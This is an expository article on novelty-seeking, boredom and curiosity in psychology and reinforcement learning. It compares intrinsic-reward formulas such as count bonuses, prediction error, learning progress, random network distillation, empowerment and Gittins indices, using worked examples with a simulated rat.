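# Novelty-seeking and boredom avoidance as drives in learning agents

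## What novelty-seeking, boredom and reward mean in learning agents

Novelty-seeking is the tendency of an animal, a person or an artificial agent to approach things it has rarely encountered. Boredom is an unpleasant state that drives a person or animal away from an activity that no longer informs or engages them. In artificial agents, the word refers only to a signal that plays the same role. Psychologists study both alongside curiosity and play. Computer scientists study them within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Both fields face the puzzle of why behaviour continues after an animal has met its needs and when nobody is offering it a reward.

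### Behaviour that no bodily need explains

The theory of motivation that the American psychologist Clark Hull developed in the 1940s could not easily explain such behaviour. Hull held that bodily deficits produce drives such as hunger and thirst, that these drives energise behaviour, and that an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever reduces the deficit. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly accompanies this relief also becomes rewarding, a process called secondary reinforcement. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) summarises the theory as tracing all behaviour to a primary need, either directly or through learning.

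Animals explore even when they get no food or water for it. Barto notes that under certain conditions hungry rats would rather explore unfamiliar spaces than eat, that rats endure the pain of an electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and that monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. In the best-known case, Harry Harlow and two colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical puzzle in 1950. The monkeys worked at the latches for many hours and learned to open them without error, although they received no food or water for doing so.

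A follower of Hull could reply that exploring became a secondary reward because it had led to primary rewards earlier in the animal's life. But children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn the association. A secondary reward also loses its force unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding without this. The second objection seems harder to answer. Daniel Berlyne, a leading experimental psychologist of curiosity, also judged it increasingly improbable that hunger, thirst, sex or fear lay behind exploration (Berlyne, 1970, *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish translation of his 1966 article in *Science*).

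The easy way to repair drive theory was to add more drives. Harlow's group proposed a manipulation drive, and other researchers proposed drives for exploration and for activity. The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* presents such drives as postulates for behaviour that neither primary nor acquired drives could explain. Robert White objected in 1959 that they were not drives in Hull's sense, because they involve no tissue deficit. He also noted that exploration tails off, with no act that ends it the way eating ends hunger. Exploring animals also seek out novelty, so an increase in the supposed drive can be reinforcing, whereas Hull's theory requires a decrease. White instead proposed one general motive to deal effectively with the environment. Kidd and Hayden (2015) remark in passing, in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, that counting curiosity as a basic drive more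 or less gives up on finding its direct cause.

Berlyne asked which properties of a stimulus make an animal or a person explore it. He identified a group he called collative properties, which includes novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. They all depend on a comparison, either between parts of what is in view or between the present and the past, so the same picture can be novel to one viewer and familiar to another. In one experiment he showed people pairs of animal drawings. The drawing on one side stayed the same for ten trials while the other changed, and people spent less and less time looking at the repeated one. People looked longer at more complex figures, but looking time fell when the complexity became extreme, and the peak varied a good deal between individuals.

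He also divided exploration into two kinds. In specific exploration, an animal looks for a particular piece of information it lacks. In diversive exploration, it seeks stimulation from any source because its surroundings offer too little novelty or variety. In a preliminary experiment, he let people press a key to replace a blurred picture with a sharp one. A sharp version of the same picture worked better as a reward than a sharp picture of something else. Novelty-seeking alone doesn't explain that preference, so the result suggests that people wanted the missing information, as in specific exploration.

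### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning makes it possible to state these ideas exactly. Picture a simulated rat in a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C. Every run starts in A, and C contains a food pellet. The room the rat occupies is the *state*. Its possible *actions* are to move left or right. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here 1 for reaching the pellet and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always go right". The agent's aim is to maximise the return it expects, where the return from time *t* is

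G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, going right from B brings the pellet at once, for a return of 1. Going right from A brings nothing on the first step and the pellet on the second, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, so B has a value of 1 and A has a value of 0.9.

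The agent has to estimate these values from experience. Once it has done so, moving from A to B raises the return it predicts, and in many algorithms that rise reinforces the move, even though room B contains no food. Barto points out that this reproduces secondary reinforcement, with the learned value serving the same function as Hull's learned association.

The old dispute over whether exploration is basic or derives from ordinary reward can be stated in terms of the reward function. If exploration is basic, the function should include a term for it alongside the reward for food pellets. If it is derived, the function includes only the reward for pellets, and exploration has to come from the agent's estimates of what it will lead to. Barto and his colleagues include a term for exploration, citing evidence that exploring does not need secondary reinforcement.

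Barto argues that every reward signal arises inside the organism. Some readers object to calling any reward intrinsic because the standard reinforcement learning diagram shows reward arriving from the environment, but Barto says they misread the diagram. Its "agent" is only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and its "environment" includes the rest of the body and brain. A food pellet is an object in the world, but a reward system inside the animal computes the reward signal when the animal meets the pellet. The reward signals that follow a pat on the head or a drink of water when thirsty also arise inside the organism.

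Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in the information they depend on. An extrinsic reward depends on an outcome in the world, such as food, money or points. An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience or knowledge, regardless of what the task rewards. If a rat is equally hungry each time, a food pellet is as rewarding on the hundredth run as on the first. A reward for entering rarely visited rooms shrinks with every visit, because the rat's record of visits changes even though the room does not. "Intrinsic" therefore does not mean "internal", nor does it mean "triggered from within", since a strange object on the floor can trigger curiosity. Researchers have written many formulas for intrinsic rewards, which differ in the feature of the agent's knowledge they measure.

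Barto himself doubts that the line is sharp. He sees a continuum between food, which affects survival and reproduction almost directly, and play and exploration, which affect them through a long and uncertain chain of consequences. His evolutionary argument also shows that whether a motive is basic depends on the time scale. Natural selection may have built in a reward for exploring because explorers found more food and left more offspring. The motive would then be derivative over the history of the species but basic within each animal's lifetime, which is the time scale Hull's critics had in mind.

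Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" more widely than this. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) quotes Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who define it as doing something for its inherent satisfaction and not for a separable consequence. Someone who gardens for pleasure fits this definition, whether or not they learn anything from it. Oudeyer and his co-authors warn that such a definition can become circular, and they treat Berlyne's informational properties as the better starting point for mathematical models.

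### Three claims about an agent that explores

Room B now also has a closed door that the rat has never opened. On each run the rat can collect the pellet in C or go through the door, but not both. There is a 0.3 probability that the door leads to two pellets on every run, and a 0.7 probability that it never leads to any. We assume that the rat's estimates reflect these odds, and we ignore discounting. The rat *exploits* if it takes the best option it knows, which is the pellet in C, and *explores* if it tries the door.

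The weakest claim one can make about an agent is that it explores. A rat whose program picks a random action one time in ten will eventually open the door, even if the program represents neither information nor novelty.

A stronger claim is that the agent explores because the information will bring more reward later. If only one run remains, opening the door yields 0.6 pellets on average instead of a certain 1, so a rat that cares only about food should leave it shut. With ten runs left, opening the door still loses an average of 0.4 pellets on the current run. But with probability 0.3 the rat discovers a place that yields one extra pellet on each of the nine later runs, an expected gain of 2.7. This gain is the *value of information*, the extra future reward expected from what the agent would learn by taking an action. In this example, opening the door increases the expected total whenever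 at least three runs remain, so the rat explores systematically even though its reward function contains only food.

The strongest claim is that the agent values novelty for its own sake. An *exploration bonus* is an amount added to the rat's reward for going through a door it has never opened. With a bonus of 0.5, the door is worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 on the last run, more than the pellet in C, so the rat opens it even though it will never be able to use what it finds. The bonus can also be negative, which would represent the avoidance of new things that Oudeyer and colleagues say a large body of evidence also shows in rats, monkeys and people.

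People often move from the weakest of these claims to the strongest, and ordinary observation does little to correct them because all three rats open the door. The last run distinguishes the rat that wants only food from the one with the bonus. Kidd and Hayden describe a similar test, in which people explored more when they had more choices ahead of them, as an agent should if it explores for later gain. They also describe a study in which people chose among pictures with unknown payoffs and favoured unfamiliar ones, although familiarity had no bearing on the payoff. That looks like a liking for novelty itself, but people would also choose this way if they had learned outside the laboratory that new things tend to be worth trying.

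This second reading is hard to exclude, especially with subjects that cannot explain their behavior. Kidd and Hayden suggest that a monkey that works for a view of its surroundings may be assuming that the view will be useful. The best evidence comes from tasks in which information cannot help. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) separate experiments where information is neutral, so that the subject's winnings are the same whatever it looks at, from those where information is useful or costly. In a costly case reported by Oudeyer and colleagues, monkeys gave up a little juice to see a cue that showed how large their reward would be. Even so, an animal could be applying a rule that serves it well elsewhere, and Modirshanechi and colleagues treat it as an open question whether curiosity in useful and costly tasks is purely a desire for information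 or partly a means to external rewards.

Kidd and Hayden prefer not to wait for an answer, and define curiosity loosely as a drive state for information, whatever its cause. That definition is reasonable for a survey of behaviour but less helpful to someone writing a reward function, because modelling each of the three rats requires a different program.

### Pull, push and the word "drive"

Curiosity is a motive that draws an agent towards particular information, whereas boredom makes the present activity less appealing without directing the agent to another. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is an adaptive signal for managing the choice between exploring and exploiting, and that this may be why behaviour that yields no information came to feel aversive.

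When an agent has only two options, pull and push are indistinguishable. A bonus of 0.5 on the unopened door and a penalty of 0.5 on the pellet run both send the rat through the door. If there is another familiar room, D, worth a reliable 0.8 pellets, the bonus and the penalty lead to different choices. With the bonus, the door is worth 1.1, C is worth 1 and D is worth 0.8, so the rat takes the door. With the penalty, the values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, so the rat goes to D, where it has nothing to learn. An agent can also leave an activity without any push. If a novelty reward helped keep it there, another option will eventually be worth more as that reward fades. The departure looks like boredom from outside, but the program contains no aversive signal.

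Feelings don't neatly separate novelty-seeking from boredom avoidance either. Berlyne defined curiosity as the discomfort of lacking information, which makes it seem like a drive to escape an unpleasant state, though by finding something specific. His diversive exploration, which accepts stimulation from any source, is much closer to what most people mean by being bored.

Both words can refer to a *state* or a *trait*. A state is a passing condition, such as wanting to know the answer to a question you just heard, while a trait is a lasting tendency, such as being easily bored. Someone who bores easily may be absorbed right now, so a questionnaire about the trait doesn't measure the state. In an artificial agent, the closest equivalent of a state is the size of the bonus or penalty at one time step, and the closest equivalent of a trait is the fixed weight a programmer gives these signals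 relative to extrinsic reward.

A "drive" here is defined by its role in producing behavior, whether or not any feeling accompanies it. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) recount that the psychologist Robert Woodworth took the word from mechanics, where it means the supply of energy that sets a machine moving. Kidd and Hayden allow that the drive for information may be conscious or unconscious. Barto observes that reinforcement learning uses reward without reference to any feeling of pleasantness. A programmer who gives a simulated rat a "novelty drive" has added a term to a sum, and the rat "gets bored" with room C when that sum is higher somewhere else.

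## Formulas that turn novelty into a reward

The simulated rat received a fixed bonus of 0.5 for an unopened door. A working agent has to compute its intrinsic reward from its own records at every step, and designers have chosen very different formulas for this. Some count the agent's visits, some measure how badly a prediction failed, and some measure how much the agent's predictions have improved. Others ignore learning and measure how many options a state leaves open. These formulas often produce similar behaviour early in an agent's life, but the behaviour differs once the agent has learned what it can and the formula still rewards it for something.

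### How the bonus enters the value of an action

In most designs the intrinsic reward *i* is simply added to the extrinsic reward *e*, and the learning algorithm handles the sum as it would any reward. Q-learning is a standard algorithm of this kind. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action *a* in state *s*, and after each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

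Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [e + i + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent has reached, *b* runs over the actions available there, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose there are no pellets, all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and going through the door in room B for the *n*th time gives a bonus of 1/√n. The first time through the door raises its estimate from 0 to 0.5. On the next run, moving from A to B gives no bonus, but B now has an action with an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The rat now heads for room B, which it already knows well, because of what lies behind the door.

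The reward keeps falling while the rat learns to predict it. The second passage gives a reward of 0.71 and raises the estimate for the door to 0.60. The third gives only 0.58, and from then on the rat always expects a little more novelty than it gets. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, notes that a good algorithm would have to predict this decline, and that traditional reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee optimal behaviour in such situations. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, reduce the lag by having their simulated agents learn a model of the environment. The agents use this model to compute values from the latest intrinsic rewards, but they still plan as if those rewards will stay the same.

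When a game ends, the extrinsic return has to stop, since otherwise an agent could score near the start, die on purpose and do it again. But something new in the next game is worth as much to an explorer as something new in this one, so the intrinsic return should continue. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a separate value estimate for each kind of reward and adds them together, and only the intrinsic estimate includes rewards from later games. A companion paper about agents with no extrinsic reward, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), treats death as an ordinary transition. The agents learned to avoid it anyway, because dying sent them back to opening scenes they could already predict.

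### A lamp, a coin and fifty pictures

The simplest intrinsic reward is a count bonus, β/√N(s, a), where N is the number of times the agent has taken action *a* in state *s* and β sets the scale. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain that the bonus uses a square root because an agent's uncertainty about an action's rewards and transitions shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Theorists can then add the bonus to the value equation and limit how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy.

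If the agent's model gave the observed next state a probability P(s′ | s, a), the surprise is −log₂ P(s′ | s, a) bits. An outcome with a predicted probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one quarter carries 2. Many programs use the squared prediction error instead, which is equivalent up to a scale factor and an added constant when the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width.

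Information gain compares the agent's model before and after the observation. Gruaz and colleagues compute it from the old predictions P and the new predictions P′ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D(P ‖ P′) = Σ P log₂ (P / P′)

The sum is over all possible outcomes, and it is zero if the observation changes nothing. Bellemare and colleagues use a related definition, which compares the weights the agent gives to competing models instead of comparing predictions.

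An agent might have two buttons, one that always lights a lamp and one that tosses a fair coin. The agent doesn't know this, so it estimates probabilities with the rule that Gruaz and colleagues use, which starts from equal odds and counts that starting guess as one observation. With two possible outcomes, an outcome seen *C* times in *n* trials gets the probability (*C* + ½)/(*n* + 1). After one press, the agent gives the lamp a 0.75 chance of lighting again, so the next lighting has a surprise of −log₂ 0.75 = 0.42 bits. That second press raises the estimate to 0.83, an information gain of 0.032 bits.

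The table gives the rewards for the next trial, with β = 1. The coin's figures are averages over heads and tails, and they assume that the first 10 and the first 100 tosses split evenly.

| Trials so far | Source | Count bonus | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.032 |
| 1 | Coin | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Lamp | 0.32 | 0.067 | 0.00025 |
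| 10 | Coin | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | Lamp | 0.10 | 0.0072 | 0.00000035 |
| 100 | Coin | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.000069 |

The count bonus is the same for both buttons because it depends only on how often the agent has pressed them. Surprise differs between the buttons, but not in a helpful way. After a single toss, the agent wrongly leans towards the side it has seen, which pushes the coin's average surprise above one bit. After that, the average stays at about one bit, so the thousandth toss brings as much reward as the tenth. The coin's information gain shrinks, but it is larger than the lamp's at every stage because the agent needs more trials to establish that a coin is fair than that a lamp never fails. An agent that seeks information gain would spend somewhat longer on the coin and then lose interest in it.

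With a screen that shows one of 50 pictures at random instead of the coin, surprise settles at log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits a press. The novelty bonus depends on what the agent counts. If it counts presses, the bonus after 100 of them is 0.10, the same as for the lamp. But novelty in the strict sense concerns what the agent has seen, and after 100 presses each picture has come up only about twice. The bonus for a typical picture is therefore 1/√2 = 0.71, seven times the lamp's. The agent needs about 5,000 presses to see each picture 100 times and bring the bonus down to 0.10. So an agent that seeks novelty also loses interest in noise, but fifty times more slowly than in the lamp. The information gain from the screen also starts fairly high, since there are 50 frequencies to learn, but falls to about a millionth of a bit by 5,000 presses.

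Some measures of novelty never fade. Gruaz and colleagues define a state's novelty as −log p(s), where p(s) is roughly the share of the agent's observations that fell on that state. If one state becomes less novel, others become more so, and in the long run the agent spreads its visits almost evenly across states. This is useful for patrolling a building, but less so in a world of ten rooms and a screen with 50 pictures, where an agent that visits all 60 states equally spends five sixths of its time in front of the screen.

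The *noisy-TV problem* is the attraction of a curious agent to randomness from which it can learn nothing. In the usual thought experiment, an agent rewarded for prediction errors comes across a television showing white noise. Burda and colleagues point out that a coin toss would work just as well, which is true for an agent that seeks surprise. An agent that seeks novelty soon stops earning much reward from a coin, so only a source with many different outcomes can hold it. If the screen never repeats a picture, the agent has no reason ever to leave.

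Information gain avoids the trap, but it is often impractical to calculate for a complex model, and the reward can fade too fast. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for the models they consider, information gain is never larger than 1/N, and they cite an earlier result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. For example, when N = 100, the agent's estimate of an action's worth may still be off by about 0.1, but a 1/N bonus has dropped to 0.01, so the agent may abandon the best action. This is a problem only if the purpose of exploring is to collect extrinsic reward. However, Gruaz and colleagues note that an agent whose only goal is an accurate model has no reward left once the model is accurate, and ends up acting at random.

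### Schmidhuber's step from errors to improvements

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a curious agent made of two neural networks. A world model predicted the next inputs from earlier inputs and actions, and a controller chose the actions. The controller received an intrinsic reward in proportion to the model's errors. Because the model learned from those errors, the reward in any one place should shrink and the controller should move on. Schmidhuber called this curiosity and boredom, although the "boredom" was only the fading of the reward. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he concedes that the design optimistically assumed the model would improve wherever its error was high. The model never improves in a place that is noisy, or in one that is perfectly regular but too complicated for it to learn.

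His remedy was to reward the improvement. If e_n is the model's error on some event and e_{n+1} is its error on the same event after one more observation, the intrinsic reward is the *learning progress*

e_n − e_{n+1}

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, built this from the following parts:

- M, the world model, predicts the next input from the present input and the action.
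- C, the confidence module, predicts how unreliable M will be in that situation, for instance the probability that M is wrong or the size of its error.
- A, the controller, chooses the action.
- Q and U estimate long-run reward, Q for an action taken on a given input and U for the input alone.

At each step the controller usually chooses the action with the highest Q, and occasionally a random one. The system observes the result, adjusts M to predict better in similar situations, and adjusts C to match M's prediction record. The reward is any extrinsic reward plus the drop in C's estimate during these adjustments. The system then uses that reward to update Q and U, and trains A to favour the action with the highest Q.

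Suppose C estimates the probability that M is wrong. If one press of the lamp button lowers this estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, the controller earns 0.25. For the coin, C's estimate stays around 0.5. A run of lucky guesses may lower it and earn the controller a little, but when the luck ends, the estimate rises again and the controller loses what it gained. Without discounting, the rewards from any one source add up to the total fall in its expected error, so the lamp can yield at most 0.5 in total, whereas rewards for errors can add up without limit.

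Schmidhuber also sketched a version in which another network predicts how M's output will change as a result of learning. The reward is the absolute value of that predicted change. When M learns from coin tosses, heads and tails shift its prediction in opposite directions, so the average change is close to zero even though each toss changes M a little.

He tested the first design in an artificial world with 100 states, where the environment's reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the curious agent concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. This result supports directing exploration by expected progress. But the test didn't include the 1990 design, so it doesn't show how much was gained by rewarding improvements instead of errors.

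An agent can learn to expect progress in a place it has never visited. Schmidhuber's later overview gives the example of a world of red and blue boxes, where every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. No two boxes have the same contents, but the controller can learn the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box.

Schmidhuber and two colleagues used information gain as a reward in 1995, and the same overview presents it as another measure of learning progress. His most general version defines progress as compression and rewards the agent for each bit it saves when an improved model re-encodes its past observations. Under any of these definitions, what counts as noise depends on the learner. A program that gathers statistics on recent digits of π would find them random and soon stop processing them, although a very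 short algorithm generates them all.

Learning progress is hard to measure. The agent has to test the old and new versions of its model on the same data, in theory on its whole history, though Schmidhuber says that practical systems have tested on only parts of it. A skill that takes long practice before errors start to fall also earns no reward at first, so the agent may drop it too early. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wrote that no computationally feasible way of measuring learning progress was known. That may have been too pessimistic. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, cite several systems that use learning progress to choose among goals, where it typically steers the agent towards those of intermediate difficulty. But choosing goals is easier than scoring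 every frame of a video game, and for scoring frames researchers mostly went back to counts and errors and tried to fix their flaws.

### Making the formulas work on images

An agent that sees the world through a camera or a game screen almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Nearly every image's count is therefore 0 or 1, so a count bonus doesn't help identify which images are familiar. Rewarding prediction error is also a problem, because most of the pixels that are hard to predict don't matter.

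*Pseudo-counts*, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced, recover a count from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image based on the images it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image now and ρ′ the probability the model would give it after seeing it once more. If the model were really keeping a tally, with N̂ sightings of this image out of n̂ in total, then ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations gives

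N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model assigns a game screen a probability of 0.02. If one more sighting would raise it to 0.03, the pseudo-count is N̂ = 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, equivalent to about two sightings. If one more sighting would raise it only to 0.021, N̂ is 19.6. The pseudo-count is higher in the second case because seeing a familiar screen again hardly changes the model. Because the model generalises, a screen the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles earlier ones. The bonus is β/√(N̂ + 0.01), where the 0.01 prevents division by zero.

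Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent alternated between waiting and moving up, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time it happened, then grew roughly in line with the true number of arrivals, even though the cars were in different positions each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but for a novelty bonus the ranking of states by count matters more than the size of the counts.

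Pseudo-counts depend on a density model that learns from each frame as it arrives and raises an image's probability every time it sees that image. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives these requirements as the reason pseudo-counts are hard to approximate in practice. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) uses the *prediction gain*, log ρ′ − log ρ, which is close to a measure of learning progress. The count bonus and the progress reward are therefore more closely related than their formulas suggest, although the progress here is in learning which images are common, not what follows from an action.

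Pathak and colleagues took the other route and kept the prediction error, but changed what the agent has to predict. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of every leaf, so an agent with a reward for pixel errors will watch them forever, although the leaves make no difference to it. Their *intrinsic curiosity module* first turns each image s_t into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s_t). An inverse model looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task shapes the features. Nothing about the leaves helps to identify the action, so the features have no reason to include them. A forward model then predicts the next features from the present features and the action, and its error is the reward:

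i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover both what the agent controls and outside things that can affect it, such as a car with another driver. The training task clearly favours only what the agent controls. Burda and colleagues observe in their large-scale study that such features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately influence.

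The module also fails when the agent controls the noise. If the agent has a remote control that brings up a random channel with each press, a change of picture is strong evidence that it pressed the button. Representing the picture therefore helps the inverse model identify the action, but the forward model still cannot predict which picture will come. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that earlier researchers had demonstrated this weakness with such a remote control. Lintunen and colleagues describe a variant that rewards the *change* in these features, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new state, ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖/√N(s_{t+1}). The agent therefore seeks actions that have an effect, and the reward shrinks as the same result recurs.

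*Random network distillation* removes the need to predict the future. Burda and colleagues start with a neural network whose weights they set at random and never change, the target. It turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x) that mean nothing in particular. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the images the agent has seen. The bonus is the predictor's error,

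i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f̂(x) is the predictor's output. Neural networks usually do better on inputs like those they have trained on, so the error is small for familiar images and large for strange ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit there were, the smaller the error on new examples of it.

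The case for random network distillation starts from the reasons a prediction can be wrong. The learner may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the learner may lack information or capacity, or training may have failed to find a good solution. Only the first indicates novelty. In random network distillation, the right answer is a fixed function of the image, so it isn't random, and the designer can give the predictor enough capacity to match the target. Imperfect training can still cause errors. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) identifies the method's main weakness as inconsistent bonuses at both the start and end of training.

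Random network distillation solves the noisy-TV problem when the screen shows only coin flips. Heads and tails are two images, and the predictor soon learns both, even though the order is unpredictable. With 50 pictures the same thing happens more slowly. White noise that never repeats still attracts the agent, because every image is new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent could switch on a screen of fresh random noise at any time, and the noise drew the highest intrinsic reward of the situations measured. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a small maze contained a value that changed at random on every step, and an agent using random network distillation lingered there longer than an agent with a different exploration method. In a small place without noise, the reward can instead run out. *Curiosity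 in Hindsight* (2022) reports that in a small maze such an agent explored everything and then lost interest, because no reward was left. Random network distillation is better understood as a way of counting images without a density model than as a measure of what can be learned.

### Rewards that do not wear off

The remaining two formulas concern what an agent can do, and an agent that already knows its world completely could still pursue either of them. *Empowerment* measures how much control the agent has over the next state:

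Emp(s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H is the entropy, the average surprise in bits. The first term measures how varied the next state S′ could be, and the second measures how uncertain S′ remains once the agent has chosen its action A. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. If a room has four buttons and each reliably opens a different door, pressing them equally often gives four equally likely outcomes, or 2 bits. No uncertainty remains once the button is known, so the empowerment is 2 bits. A fifth button that opens the same door as the first would not increase it. If every button instead opens one of the four doors at random, the uncertainty stays at 2 bits whichever button the agent presses, so the empowerment is 0. Researchers also compute empowerment over several steps, using sequences of actions instead of single ones.

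An agent that seeks empowerment is therefore not drawn to noise, but it may not be drawn to unexplored places either. If it has never pressed the four buttons and assumes the same odds for each, it rates the room at 0 bits. Gruaz and colleagues call this version *naive empowerment* because it relies on the agent's own estimates, and they found that it consistently explored poorly. They add that most earlier work assumed the agent already knew how its world behaves and used empowerment to find positions of control rather than to explore. Even with that knowledge, the agent tends to settle into a routine. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues simulated empowerment-seeking agents with a limited energy supply, which went back and forth between the middle of a room, where they had the most options,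 and the food.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose the *maximum occupancy principle* instead. The agent earns most when it does something it was unlikely to do and arrives somewhere it was unlikely to arrive:

i = −α log π(a | s) − β log p(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses the action, and p(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of the next state. Averaged over time, the formula rewards varied actions and varied outcomes, with weights α and β (unrelated to the learning rate and bonus scale above). If both weights are 1 and the agent chooses evenly among the four buttons, it receives 2 bits per step in the reliable room and 4 in the random room. Empowerment, by contrast, favours the reliable room.

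The noisy TV problem therefore recurs in a milder form. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of four rooms noisy, so that any action in it moved the agent to a random neighbouring spot. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, while those with a higher discount factor spent less because they gave more weight to the risk of running out of energy where they could not steer towards food. Setting β to 0 removes the direct reward for noise, and most of the demonstrations use that setting.

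The agent doesn't need a separate instruction to stay alive. Death leaves only one possible action and one possible state forever, so its value is 0, and the agent avoids it to the extent that futures with more options are worth more. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, an action that leads to a state with a value of 2 is about six times as likely as one that leads to death. The agent can still choose death, though in practice the odds against it are much higher when the living state has a long future ahead of it.

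Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues stress that such an agent's interests do not depend on its experience. This keeps it from running out of motivation, but the formula therefore does not describe novelty-seeking, because a room with many options gives as much reward on the thousandth visit as on the first. The principle also reverses Hull's account of exploration, since the agent eats so that it can keep moving.

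## Whether an ideal reward-seeker needs curiosity

The simulated rat that cared only about food had no novelty bonus, yet it opened the unknown door whenever at least three runs remained. Any agent that plans perfectly under uncertainty can likewise do without one. It assigns a probability to every world it might be in, updates those probabilities as it observes, and compares whole plans by their expected reward. A plan that begins with looking behind the door also covers what the rat will do after it has looked, so the plan's expected reward already includes the value of the information. Adding a novelty bonus can only leave the agent's choice unchanged or push it towards a plan it expects to be worse.

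By this argument, curiosity is redundant in an ideal agent. How much that matters for rats, people and programs depends on how far they are from ideal and whether they seek only reward.

### Perfect exploration without a bonus

In the 1970s the British statistician John Gittins found a practical way to plan perfectly in one kind of problem. A player faces a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs and pulls one lever at a time, and later payoffs count for less. Gittins gave each machine an index, defined as the steady payment per turn that would be as attractive as playing the machine, if the player could give up the machine for the payment at any time. He proved that always playing the machine with the highest index maximises the expected discounted reward.

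The rat's door works as such a machine. It leads to two pellets on every run with probability 0.3 and to nothing with probability 0.7. Let the rat have unlimited runs and a discount factor of 0.9 per run, and call the index λ. If the rat finds pellets, it stays and gets two a run. If it finds nothing, it switches to the payment from the next run on, which is worth 0.9λ per run. So

λ = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.9λ

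which gives λ = 1.62. Room C, with its certain pellet, has an index of 1, so the rat opens the door. The first try yields only 0.6 pellets on average, and the remaining 1.02 has the same effect as an exploration bonus, although it comes entirely from food the rat may eat later. With a discount factor of 0.5 the index is 0.92 and the rat leaves the door shut. After one look the index becomes 2 or 0, and no bonus is left because the rat has nothing more to learn.

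Gittins's proof requires that the machines stay the same while nobody plays them, and that the player can reach any of them at every turn. An animal in a building meets neither condition, since going through one door takes it away from the others. It would have to plan over every sequence of actions and observations. With four actions and two possible results of each, there are about 10¹⁸ sequences over 20 steps. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete even over a limited number of steps. An efficient method for such planning would also efficiently solve every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and few computer scientists expect to find one.

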